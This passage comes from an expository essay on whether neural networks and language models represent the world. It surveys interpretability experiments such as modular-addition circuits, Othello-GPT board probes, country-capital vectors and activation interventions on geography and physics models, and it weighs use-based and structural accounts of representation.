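Testing an explanation of an error calls for the opposite intervention. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model trained to judge grammar, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher attributes this to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. We can change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the researcher's explanation.

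*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a network represents less general and so less explanatory. This is a drawback if we want to know what a network represents overall. But tying representation to a task suits a use-based account, since a network may use a structure in one task and ignore it in another, as some language models seem to do.

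The criteria also concern the information that a state carries. Williams points out that Harding's account deals with the use of informational links, whereas a structural account needs evidence that the network uses relations *between* states.

### World models that affect the output

The computer scientists Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) tried to make a similar distinction precise in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by a network. The world, W, is a living room. A camera turns the state of the room, w, into an image, α(w). The early layers, f₁, turn the image into activations, and the later layers, f₂, turn the activations into motor commands.

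Let M be a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. We can find this position by measuring the room, which gives φ₁(w), or by applying a simple probe, g, to the activations. The activations contain a world model if both methods give the same answer:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w).

The functions g and φ₁ must both be simple, because a complicated enough g could produce almost anything from almost any activations. Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input, and *emergent* only if none could extract it from the output. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Li and colleagues therefore think it would take more work to show that the dates and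 places found in language models are learned in this sense.

None of this involves the later layers. A network's activations could have two parts, with the floor plan in one part and the later layers reading only the other. Li and colleagues therefore define a *causal* world model by a second equation:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

Here z is the activations, and h picks out one aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left. For the left side, we run the later layers and see whether the robot turns left. For the right side, we read the robot's position with the probe and use φ₂ to predict from that position alone whether the robot will turn left. The equation holds if the prediction is right. It can hold even if the model controls only part of what the network does.

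An example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The unit affected the tone without determining which character came next.

The second equation can hold for every normal input even if the later layers never read the model. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's activations contain two copies of the robot's position, and the probe reads the first while the later layers read the second. The copies agree on every normal input, so the probe predicts the turn correctly. But if we change only the first copy, the prediction changes and the robot's movement doesn't. This is a good reason to also test the equation on activations that no normal input produces,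 as Li and colleagues suggest.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers often change activations by an *interchange intervention*, which sets part of a network to the values it would have had with a different input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the underlying theory with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

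A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B1 for whether the first pair matches and B2 for whether the second pair matches, then answers "yes" if B1 and B2 agree.

The paper gives a small hand-built network that implements this algorithm. Each object enters as a number. Two units in the first layer compare the first pair. One subtracts the second number from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. Both units therefore output zero exactly when the two numbers are equal. We can check that these units play the role of B1 as follows.

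1. Run the network on the pairs 3, 3 and 5, 5. The two units are at 0 and 0, and the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on 3, 1 and 5, 5. The two units are now at 2 and 0, and the answer is "no".
3. Run it on 3, 3 and 5, 5 again, but set the two units to 2 and 0, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction. B1 now has the value "mismatched" and B2 still has the value "matched", so the answer should be "no".

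The network does answer "no", although both pairs in its input match. Swaps that should make no difference are also useful. The pair 1, 4 puts the units at 0 and 3. If we copy these values into a run on 3, 1 and 5, 5, the first pair still counts as mismatched, so the answer should stay "no". If it changed, that would show that the later layers were responding to something other than whether the pair matches.

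Trained networks are less neatly organized. When Atticus Geiger and colleagues trained a network on this task, they could not find any set of units that played the role of B1. They did find B1 after rotating the activation space, which means measuring the same activations along different axes. An alignment map that uses only a rotation is fairly restrictive, but more complicated maps raise problems of their own.

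The same paper raises a difficulty about errors. Suppose a trained network follows the algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We can say that its activations misrepresent that pair only if we prefer this algorithm to a more complex one with the exception written into it, which would fit the network perfectly. The paper suggests that we might prefer the simpler algorithm because it predicts better, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as something to correct. Shea would appeal to the training that stabilized the network's answers.

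### From states to relations

The units in the hand-built network show that a *state* matters and how it matters. A structural account needs more than this, because on that account it is a relation between two states that represents something.

The train controller drives east whenever the state for the present station is weaker than the state for the destination. Another controller could do the same job without comparing strengths, by looking up the right action in a list of all 25 ordered pairs of states. Both controllers use the states, and swapping one of the five states for another would affect both in the same way, so this test can't show which controller compares strengths. For example, if the train is at Alder and bound for Birch, replacing v1 with v4 makes either controller drive west.

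We can tell them apart by setting the states to strengths the controllers have never handled. Suppose the controller with the list treats an unfamiliar strength as the nearest of the five familiar ones.

| Present state | Destination state | Controller that compares | Controller with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Drives east | Drives east |
| 40 | 20 | Drives west | Drives west |
| 34 | 37 | Drives east | Drives east |
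| 31 | 34 | Drives east | Stays put |
| 34 | 31 | Drives west | Stays put |

The list gives the right action for 34 and 37 only because they happen to be nearest to different entries. It fails for 31 and 34, which it treats as the same state.

A test of systematic sensitivity therefore has to vary the relation and the states separately. The output should stay the same when we change both states but keep the relation between them, and it should change in the same way each time we make the same change to the relation across many different pairs. Some of these pairs should be ones the network could not have memorised. A long enough list of memorised pairs could still pass the test, but each new pair we try makes this less likely.

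Much of the research on language models does not test whether later layers respond to relations between activations. Williams gives the example of a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who traced the effects of changing particular activations but did not test this.

### Adding numbers on circles

One of the best-understood cases is a small network that does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It had one layer, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got only those pairs right. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

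The network begins by placing each number on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The two angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it adds angles by means of two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

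It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and that answer's angle, and picks the answer with the highest score. In the example, 2 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbour 3 scores cos 30° = 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so their scores on a single circle of this kind would be almost equal. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, on which successive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

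The circles show why it matters to identify the right relation. On the circle with steps of 14 places, 0 and 8 are next to each other, but on the circle with steps of 35, they are 172 degrees apart, almost opposite. The later layers use the angle on each circle separately, whereas the overall distance between two numbers' activations combines these circles.

Three results from Nanda and colleagues support this account. A sum of cosines for the five circles accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs of numbers and all possible answers. When they removed the five circles' frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. Removing only the other frequencies, about 95 per cent of the total, slightly improved its performance.

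The removals show that the circles matter. The network also uses the same formula whichever numbers are involved, and it correctly answers pairs outside the training set, which it could not have memorised. Both are evidence that it treats angles *systematically*. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features that combine by the same identities in a different kind of network, which generates images and does modular addition with them.

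It is less clear that the network uses a relation between two vehicles in Shea's sense. He does not think that when a neuron fires at the sum of two others' rates, this makes the relation between those two rates represent anything, and the same could be true of two angles. A better candidate is a relation among three positions on the circle, where the angle for one number is the sum of the angles for two others. This corresponds to the first number being the sum of the other two on the clock. But the position for the sum belongs to a possible answer, and the network stores it in its output weights, not in an activation formed from the input. So the network relies on how the numbers are laid out around each circle, but it is not clear that it compares one vehicle with another.

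### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can place numbers on similar circles and then use the circles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some were standard one-layer transformers, which generally added angles as just described. In others, the researchers held constant the attention mechanism, which controls how a transformer combines information from different inputs. A network whose attention can't vary with its inputs has no easy way to multiply cosines and sines. These networks used a different method, which the researchers call the "pizza".

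A pizza network averages the two input points to get the point halfway between them. On a twelve-hour clock, this point is at 210 degrees for 8 and 6, and at 30 degrees for 1 and 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and their halfway points are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every other pair that adds up to 2 also has its halfway point on this line, sometimes at the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and the network computes which slices the halfway point is in.

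The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, so the halfway point can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. When two numbers are nearly opposite, the halfway point is close to the centre and the right answer gets a weaker score. The score on one circle is the clock network's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle between successive numbers. This factor is 1 when a and b are equal and falls to zero as they approach opposite sides.

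A probe for circles in the inputs' activations would find them in both kinds of network. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the networks by how the output depends on those activations. They measured whether a small change to the first number's activations has the same effect as the same change to the second's. The effects should be the same in a pizza network, because it uses only the average of the two numbers' activations. They also measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs.

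| Measure | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of changing either input | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Independence from the distance between inputs (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |

When the researchers kept only one circle at a time in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

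An intervention would also affect the two methods differently. Suppose we add a small vector to the first number's activations and subtract the same vector from the second's. This leaves their average unchanged, so a network that used only the pizza method would give the same scores. A clock network multiplies the two sets of activations, so its scores would generally change.

The distance between the two inputs is a relation between vehicles, and the pizza network's scores depend on it systematically. This dependence is a weakness of the method because it makes correct answers less secure when the inputs are far apart. Using several circles compensates for this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle, the network answered 32.8 per cent correctly. So downstream computation can be systematically sensitive to a relation that does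 nothing to explain why the system succeeds. Shea's account requires evidence of sensitivity, but that evidence can pick out a relation that represents nothing.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions networks find for modular addition. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings if the algorithm is abstract enough to leave out whether a network multiplies or averages. But we need that detail to know which relation the later layers respond to.

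### From countries to capitals

Language models are much larger, and the evidence about them is less complete. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's study of capital cities comes closest to testing systematic sensitivity. Each question followed a worked example, such as the capital of France being Paris. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also worked for many other countries. For example, it moved "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu".

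Williams reports that adding the vector often failed to change the answer but made the right city much more likely. It failed 37 per cent of the time for capital cities, and less often in some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

The result meets part of the test for systematic sensitivity, because the same change has a similar effect on many different states. But it has two possible explanations. The activations for countries and capitals may be laid out in parallel, so that the same step leads from any country to its capital, and the later layers may use this layout. Or the vector may work like an instruction to name the capital, with the later layers looking up each country's capital separately. In that case, the network responds systematically to the instruction but does not use the relation between its states for Poland and Warsaw.

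Williams speculates about how the stronger claim could be true. The network might compute the difference between its activations for France and Paris in the worked example and then apply the same difference to Poland, which would mean it was using a relation between two of its own states. We could test this by changing the activations for "Paris" in the example. If the network uses the difference, shifting these activations in some direction should shift the answer about Poland in the same direction. If the network uses the example only to identify which kind of answer to give, small shifts should have little effect as long as "Paris" still counts as a capital.

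Even a clear result would apply only to differences of this kind, and each other relation would need its own test. Williams notes that a model could respond to vector addition without responding to distances between activations in general, or to whether one region of activations lies inside another.

### Structure that later layers leave unused

A network can contain a regular structure that has almost no effect on its output. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the activations for the input numbers contained six circles, but the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. An analysis of the input activations alone would have included the sixth.

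Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three main circles in their pizza network had a companion, on which numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together. The network hardly used these companions, even though they seem well suited to correcting the pizza method's weakness. It got 99.7 per cent of its answers right with only the three main circles, and 16.7 per cent with only the three companions. The researchers suspect that the companions formed early in training to help with opposite numbers, and that later training removed most of their influence while leaving them visible. If so, a network's training history can explain why a structure exists even when that structure plays little part in what the network does now.

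*Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes information that a system *could* use from information that it *does* use. The paper argues that information held in a convenient format in a brain area may not be enough for representation if it never reaches other parts of the system.

Language models can also form structures while they read. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues gave models a long list of common words that traced a random walk over a hidden grid. Each position on the grid had its own word, and the words were unrelated to one another. As the list got longer, the models' activations for the words became arranged like the grid.

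Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use such an arrangement. They tested three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2 with grids and lines of 16 or 25 positions. They first confirmed that the arrangement forms. Their main measure compared the distances between the words' activations with the number of steps between the words' positions.

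In one experiment, the models had to continue the walk with a word from a neighbouring position. They usually chose a valid word when the walk was part of their own reply and the next word followed directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to start their reply with the next word. The activations during the walk matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so a poorer match could not explain the difference.

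In a second experiment, the models had to use the grid in a new way. After the walk, they saw examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word is two squares below the first, and had to apply it to another word. The best accuracy was around 40 per cent, on the smaller grid. Choosing any neighbour seen in the walk would have given 33.3 per cent on that grid for a rule that moves one square. But when the researchers listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75 per cent right. These models could therefore learn the rule, but had difficulty applying it to positions they had to work out from the walk.

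Lepori and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is largely "inert". This is reasonable as a description of what the models can do with the grid, but the evidence doesn't show where the failure occurs. When the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their activations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. So part of the problem may be that the structure is missing where the model would have to use it, rather than present but unused.

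They also tested four commercial models from 2025, two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of these did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so the results provide little evidence about internal structure.

The successes are as hard to interpret as the failures, because a model that continues the walk correctly might be using the grid or might be using only a record of which words have followed which. Changing the activations, which Lepori and colleagues did not do, could help to decide between these explanations. Suppose we shift a word's activations only along the directions that carry the grid, so that the word appears to be in another square. The model's later layers use the grid if it then continues with neighbours of the new square. If it continues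 with the word's old neighbours, the grid may be unused even when the model gets the answer right.

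## Testing which target a network's success depends on

Even when later layers respond to a relation between activations, we have to find out what that relation corresponds to outside the network. This is difficult with language models because they learn from text, so any pattern in their activations that matches the world may do so only because the words in the text follow the same pattern.

### World structure and word statistics

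Williams raises this problem about the match Abdou and colleagues found between activations for colour words and the colours themselves. If the network depends only on how people use the words, its match with the colours is a side effect, like the railway states' match with altitude.

A side effect is harder to detect than a coincidence. If distances between states in a frog's brain happened to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, adding more states would probably spoil the match. Adding more colour words might not spoil a match with the colours, because people's use of these words follows the colours.

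Places and dates raise the same problem. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took their probes' success as evidence that language models learn more than "superficial statistics". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by replacing the activations with *static word embeddings*, which give each word a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words it tends to occur with. Barenholtz represented each place or person by averaging the lists for the words in the name, so no network processed the name.

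Static embeddings accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent in years of death for the places and historical figures from the original study. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 88 to 91 per cent for coordinates with Llama-2. The language models' advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Neither activations nor embeddings gave a good ordering of places within a country or people within a century. Barenholtz also tried a fixed list of numbers for each Wikipedia article, which avoids confusing places or people that share a name. These lists did as well as Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and as well as Llama-2-7B on years of death.

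So word associations could produce much of what the probes found. But Barenholtz did not intervene on any network, so this doesn't show that language models rely on those associations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain why the two structures are hard to separate. It predicts the arrangement of activations from regularities in how often words occur together, and finds that arrangement in both word embeddings and transformers. Many words contribute to the arrangement, so it remains even after large changes to these frequencies, and a researcher can't remove the statistical structure by altering a few pairs of words.

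### What counts as success

A use-based account selects the structure whose match with the internal model explains the network's success, so it needs a standard of success. A text-only system may not be able to succeed at anything to do with the world. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns well enough to take one person's place in the conversation, but it cannot connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller argued that language models are in the same position.

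Williams thinks the target that a model's success depends on varies with how we describe what the model does. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first. A model trained before the move still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That completion is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people will write next, because most people still write "Warsaw".

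Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at training, in line with Shea's view that history determines what counts as success. In *pre-training*, a network predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual next token. A false sentence in the text counts as much as a true one, so this training favours probable text.

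Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward for further training. The people may be told to prefer honest and helpful answers, so this training can favour an answer because it is true.

Training history is a reasonable place to look for the standard, because it explains why the network gives the answers it does. Harding instead lets researchers stipulate the task. But training history is sometimes unclear. If the people who compare responses haven't heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw". Williams could reply that they still reward answers for being true, as far as they can tell. That reply is convincing on subjects where they are usually right, but much less so where they are often mistaken or prefer confident answers.

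Adjusting weights is also only part of a network's history. A company might train several networks purely to predict text, release the one that answers the most questions correctly, and withdraw it if its answers become unreliable. On Shea's account, this selection could help make giving true answers a task function, even though it changes no weights. We should therefore consider everything that explains why a network with these dispositions is in use. Two copies of the same network could then have different standards of success if they are in use for different reasons.

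### Comparing two structures

A standard of success does not by itself determine which structure a network relies on. A network trained only to predict text might first work out the facts. Williams imagines one that has to continue a passage by someone who knows little geography. It could start from the actual capital and then change its answer to a mistake such a person would make. Another network could go directly from the names of countries to the names of cities that usually appear with them.

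Williams proposes to find out which structure the network's success depends on by varying how well the activations match each one and watching the success rate, as Shea suggests. The test works only if the structures differ somewhere, as they may for Australia and Nigeria. Williams thinks "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos".

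| Country | Capital | City that text probably pairs with it most often |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris |
| Poland | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos |

France and Poland can't separate the two structures, but Australia and Nigeria can. The test would go roughly as follows.

1. Choose a layer, and measure how well relations between its activations match the capitals and how well they match the common word pairs.
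2. Change the activations so that they match the capitals better. For example, make the step from Australia to Canberra more like the step from Poland to Warsaw.
3. Run the later layers and measure success.
4. Go back to the original activations and improve the match with the word pairs instead, for example by making the step from Australia to Sydney more like the step from Poland to Warsaw.
5. Run the later layers again and compare the two effects.

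If improving the internal model's match with one structure raises the network's success more than improving its match with another, the network probably relies on the first structure. Weakening the match with that structure should also reduce success more. Success for a network with only pre-training means giving more probability to likely continuations across many contexts, while for one trained with human feedback to give true answers, it means giving more true answers. Williams notes that these standards could lead to different conclusions about which structure the network relies on.

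The test could show that a network doesn't rely on how often a country and a city appear together, without ruling out that it relies on richer word statistics. Text may pair Australia with Sydney more often overall, but people who write "The capital of Australia is" usually continue with "Canberra". A network that had learned only which city follows a country's name *in sentences about capitals* would therefore match the facts in all four rows.

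The test needs questions that the training text does not already answer. Perth is about 3,000 km from Jakarta and 3,300 km from Sydney, although people mention it far more often with Sydney. Suppose a network has to predict these distances in a new travel guide, and its training text never gave them. If it works them out from a map, changing its activations to match the real layout better should raise the probability of the right distances, but changing them to match the word associations better should not. For predicting the currency people use in Perth, matching the word associations might help more. A network could rely on different structures for different tasks, so the result holds only for the task tested.

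### Moving cities inside a language model

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) carried out half of such a comparison in *More than Correlation*. They studied two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion weights. Distances between activations for countries matched real distances only weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2 (1 would be perfect agreement). Probes could still recover the latitudes and longitudes of cities from the activations, and more complex probes did better than linear ones.

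The researchers then used the probes to "move" cities by making a series of small changes to a city's activations, each of which brought the probe's output closer to the true coordinates or took it further away. In the first experiment, a separate classifier predicted the city's country from the last layer. With GPT-Neo, the classifier's accuracy rose when the changes moved cities towards their true locations and fell when they moved cities away. Random changes had no effect.

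Moving a city towards a specific wrong location also changed the classifier's scores in a sensible way. When the researchers moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea. The change was too small to alter the final prediction.

In the second experiment, GPT-Neo itself had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. The researchers changed the city's activations in the twelfth layer.

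| Direction of the change | Accuracy | Average change in the right country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true coordinates | Rose by 0.18 percentage points | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true coordinates | Fell to nearly zero | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was so small because the model was already close to its best. That may be right, but the two changes also differed in severity. Moving a city towards its true location has a limit, whereas moving it away can continue until the activations are unlike any the network normally produces. Such activations could damage the output for reasons unrelated to geography. The researchers report a comparison with random changes for the classifier but not for this experiment. The classifier's results are therefore more specific to location, but the researchers trained the classifier themselves, so its success is not quite the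 network's success.

Williams argues that because GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2 had no training with human feedback, success should have been measured by an answer's probability, not its truth. This probably matters little here, because people nearly always name the right country for a city.

His more serious criticism is that Chen and colleagues changed only the match with geography, not the match with a rival structure. Barenholtz's findings add to this concern because word associations are good at placing cities in the right country, and the task was to name the country. Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires presumably also moves it towards the vocabulary of South America, so both explanations predict a higher score for Argentina. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the full comparison for a language model.

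### Black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers have come closer to comparing two candidate targets in small networks that learn the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

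Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, never a picture of the board, and had to predict the next move. A probable move in these games is a legal one, so a prediction that meets one of the two standards of success in the Kraków case also meets the other. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

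The researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, but more complex probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. The researchers then changed the activations until a complex probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Using the altered board to decide which moves were legal, they counted an error for every illegal move the network predicted and every legal move it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions.

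The changes also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network could not have memorised which moves follow from these boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on a structure that matches the board.

The poor results of the linear probes depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent. Linear probes then got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with 75 per cent when the labels were "black" and "white". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise describes the network as alternating between the two players' points of view.

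Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. Both sets describe the same discs, so both match the board. But they predict different effects when we add the same vector to the activations on alternate turns.

Suppose three neighbouring squares, *a*, *b* and *c*, lie in a row, *a* is empty, and no other line of discs affects whether *a* is a legal move. When black is about to move, we find a vector that changes the disc on *b* from white to black. On the next turn, when white is about to move, we add the same vector to the activations.

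| Player to move | Disc on *b* | Disc on *c* | If the vector means "black" | If the vector means "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Black | *a* becomes illegal | *a* becomes illegal |
| White | Black | White | *a* stays legal | *a* becomes illegal |

When white is about to move, a vector that means "black" leaves the black disc on *b* unchanged, so white can still trap it by playing on *a*. A vector that means "mine" turns the disc white, so white no longer has a black disc there to trap.

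Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc using vectors for "mine" and "yours" that did not depend on the colour of the player to move. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. They give one average for 1,000 positions, not one for each player. But if the positions include roughly equal numbers of each player's turns, the vectors must have worked on both, because failing on every turn of one colour would have pushed the average above 1.

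Nanda gives more direct evidence in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an informal account of the original discovery. Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were accurate, and each was nearly the negative of the other. A direction that meant "black" on black's turns therefore meant "white" on white's turns. Nanda also found a unit that, on odd moves, seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another. On even moves, it seemed to respond to the same two squares with the colours reversed.

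The earlier changes to black and white discs had also worked, with an error of 0.12. Nanda suggests that the complex probes computed the colour by combining whose turn it was with who owned the disc. Getting the right moves by changing the activations is therefore not enough to favour either set of labels. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that one fixed vector has the same effect on every turn, which is the regularity that Shea's condition of systematic sensitivity requires. We can infer from it which relation on the board the network uses, but both candidates were already about the board.

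Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and that matching these features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99 per cent accurate. This makes it less likely that the board structure is a quirk of one network, but it does not show how the other networks use it.

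Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves were often readable from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network might be using a shortcut at this stage, since most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves. But changing the network's internal board in these positions still changed the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The network may have more than one way of finding legal moves, and its success may depend on the internal board to different degrees at different stages of the game.

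### What a network carries over to new tasks

In Othello, the set of legal next moves is a more serious alternative to the board, because different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks new tasks. They randomly assigned each board the answer 0 or 1, showed a network a few examples, and checked its answers for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with many assignments.

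If a network relies on the board, it should usually give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks' answers followed the set of legal next moves more closely than they followed the board.

This test depends only on which inputs lead to the same state, so it gives the same result whether we label the discs by colour or by owner. Researchers can therefore use it to compare targets without guessing how the network encodes them. Vafa and colleagues point out that a standard probe may read several structures from the same activations without showing which of them the network uses.

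This result may be compatible with the experiments that changed discs on the board, although the two seem to conflict. The network could use the board in its middle layers to work out the legal moves, and carry mainly the moves into its last layers. New training might then build on whatever is easiest to read in those layers. If so, the network depends on the board to predict moves, even though it does little with the board in new tasks.

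Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. In Newton's theory, the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies determine how they move, and the force of gravity follows from the masses and positions. To see whether the network had learned this structure, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet. A network that relied on Newton's theory should then have predicted the force correctly in new cases.

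Its predictions of the force were poor. When the researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted the predictions, the formula was nonsensical and changed with the sample of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that Vafa and colleagues found no sign of Newton's forces even with a transformer about as large as the language model GPT-2 and as many as 20 billion tokens of training data. The study argues that a network's inductive biases, its tendencies to generalize from limited data in one way instead of another, shape the model of the world it learns.

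Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network represents forces. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits precisely by treating them as ellipses, before Newton explained them by gravity. But the experiment tested what the network learned from new examples, which may differ from what its original success depended on. The network might have used the planets' velocities to predict their orbits and still failed to use them when it learned about forces. To test whether its orbit predictions depend on velocity, researchers could change the activations that correspond to a planet's velocity and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

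### Changing the velocity of a simulated object

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this for a simpler system. Their network predicts the motion of two circular objects that can collide in a closed arena. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries a list of 192 numbers from each time step to the next. Its training data included normal trajectories and others in which the researchers had changed one object's horizontal or vertical velocity at a particular moment.

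Liu and Chen compared the 192 numbers with and without such a change in velocity. They looked for a few directions that captured the difference and found that four were enough to pass their tests. They also fitted a formula that gives the distance to move in each direction for any requested change in velocity. It uses the objects' current positions and velocities, but not the numbers the network would have held if the velocity had really changed.

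They then added the resulting vector to the network once and let it run by itself for twelve steps. The network had to predict where both objects would go after the change, including any collision, and the simulator supplied the correct answer. A lasting effect is better evidence than a change in the next prediction alone, because the network has to keep using the altered state. The procedure met the researchers' replication standard of success in at least two of three newly trained networks.

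The vectors also had to do better than controls in which Liu and Chen made no change, a random change or a change aimed at the wrong target. If a change aimed at something else had produced the intended future just as well, the result would not have shown that the vector stood for the requested velocity. The velocity vectors passed these controls, but attempts to change an object's position in the same way failed the controls for specificity.

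Liu and Chen fitted the four directions and the formula only to changes in either horizontal or vertical velocity, but they also worked when both velocities of one object changed together. This suggests that the network responds to velocity fairly systematically within the range they tested. They do not claim that the four directions stand for four physical quantities, and the effect of the added vector quickly spread to the rest of the 192 numbers.

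A "wrong target" in these controls is an unintended change within the same simulated arena, so the controls are narrower than Williams's comparison between two structures. The simulator removes one of his difficulties because it supplies both the training data and the standard of success. One could apply his test to this network by varying how accurately its activations match the objects' velocities and measuring how well it predicts their paths. One could then do the same for a rival target such as speed, which leaves out the direction of motion.

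## What interventions on activations cannot tell apart

When an object changes direction, its velocity changes but its speed need not, so an experiment can test which of the two a network's model of motion is about. For other pairs of candidates, everything the network does would be the same whichever one the model was about, so no intervention on its activations can provide evidence for one over the other, however precisely researchers control the network.

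### Renaming the numbers

One example is the network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours by combining angles. We normally take each input, internal state and output labeled n to stand for n. But we could pick any whole number u from 1 to 112 and take them all to stand for u × n instead, subtracting 113 as often as necessary. With u = 2, the state labeled 8 stands for 16, and the state labeled 70 stands for 27, since 140 − 113 = 27.

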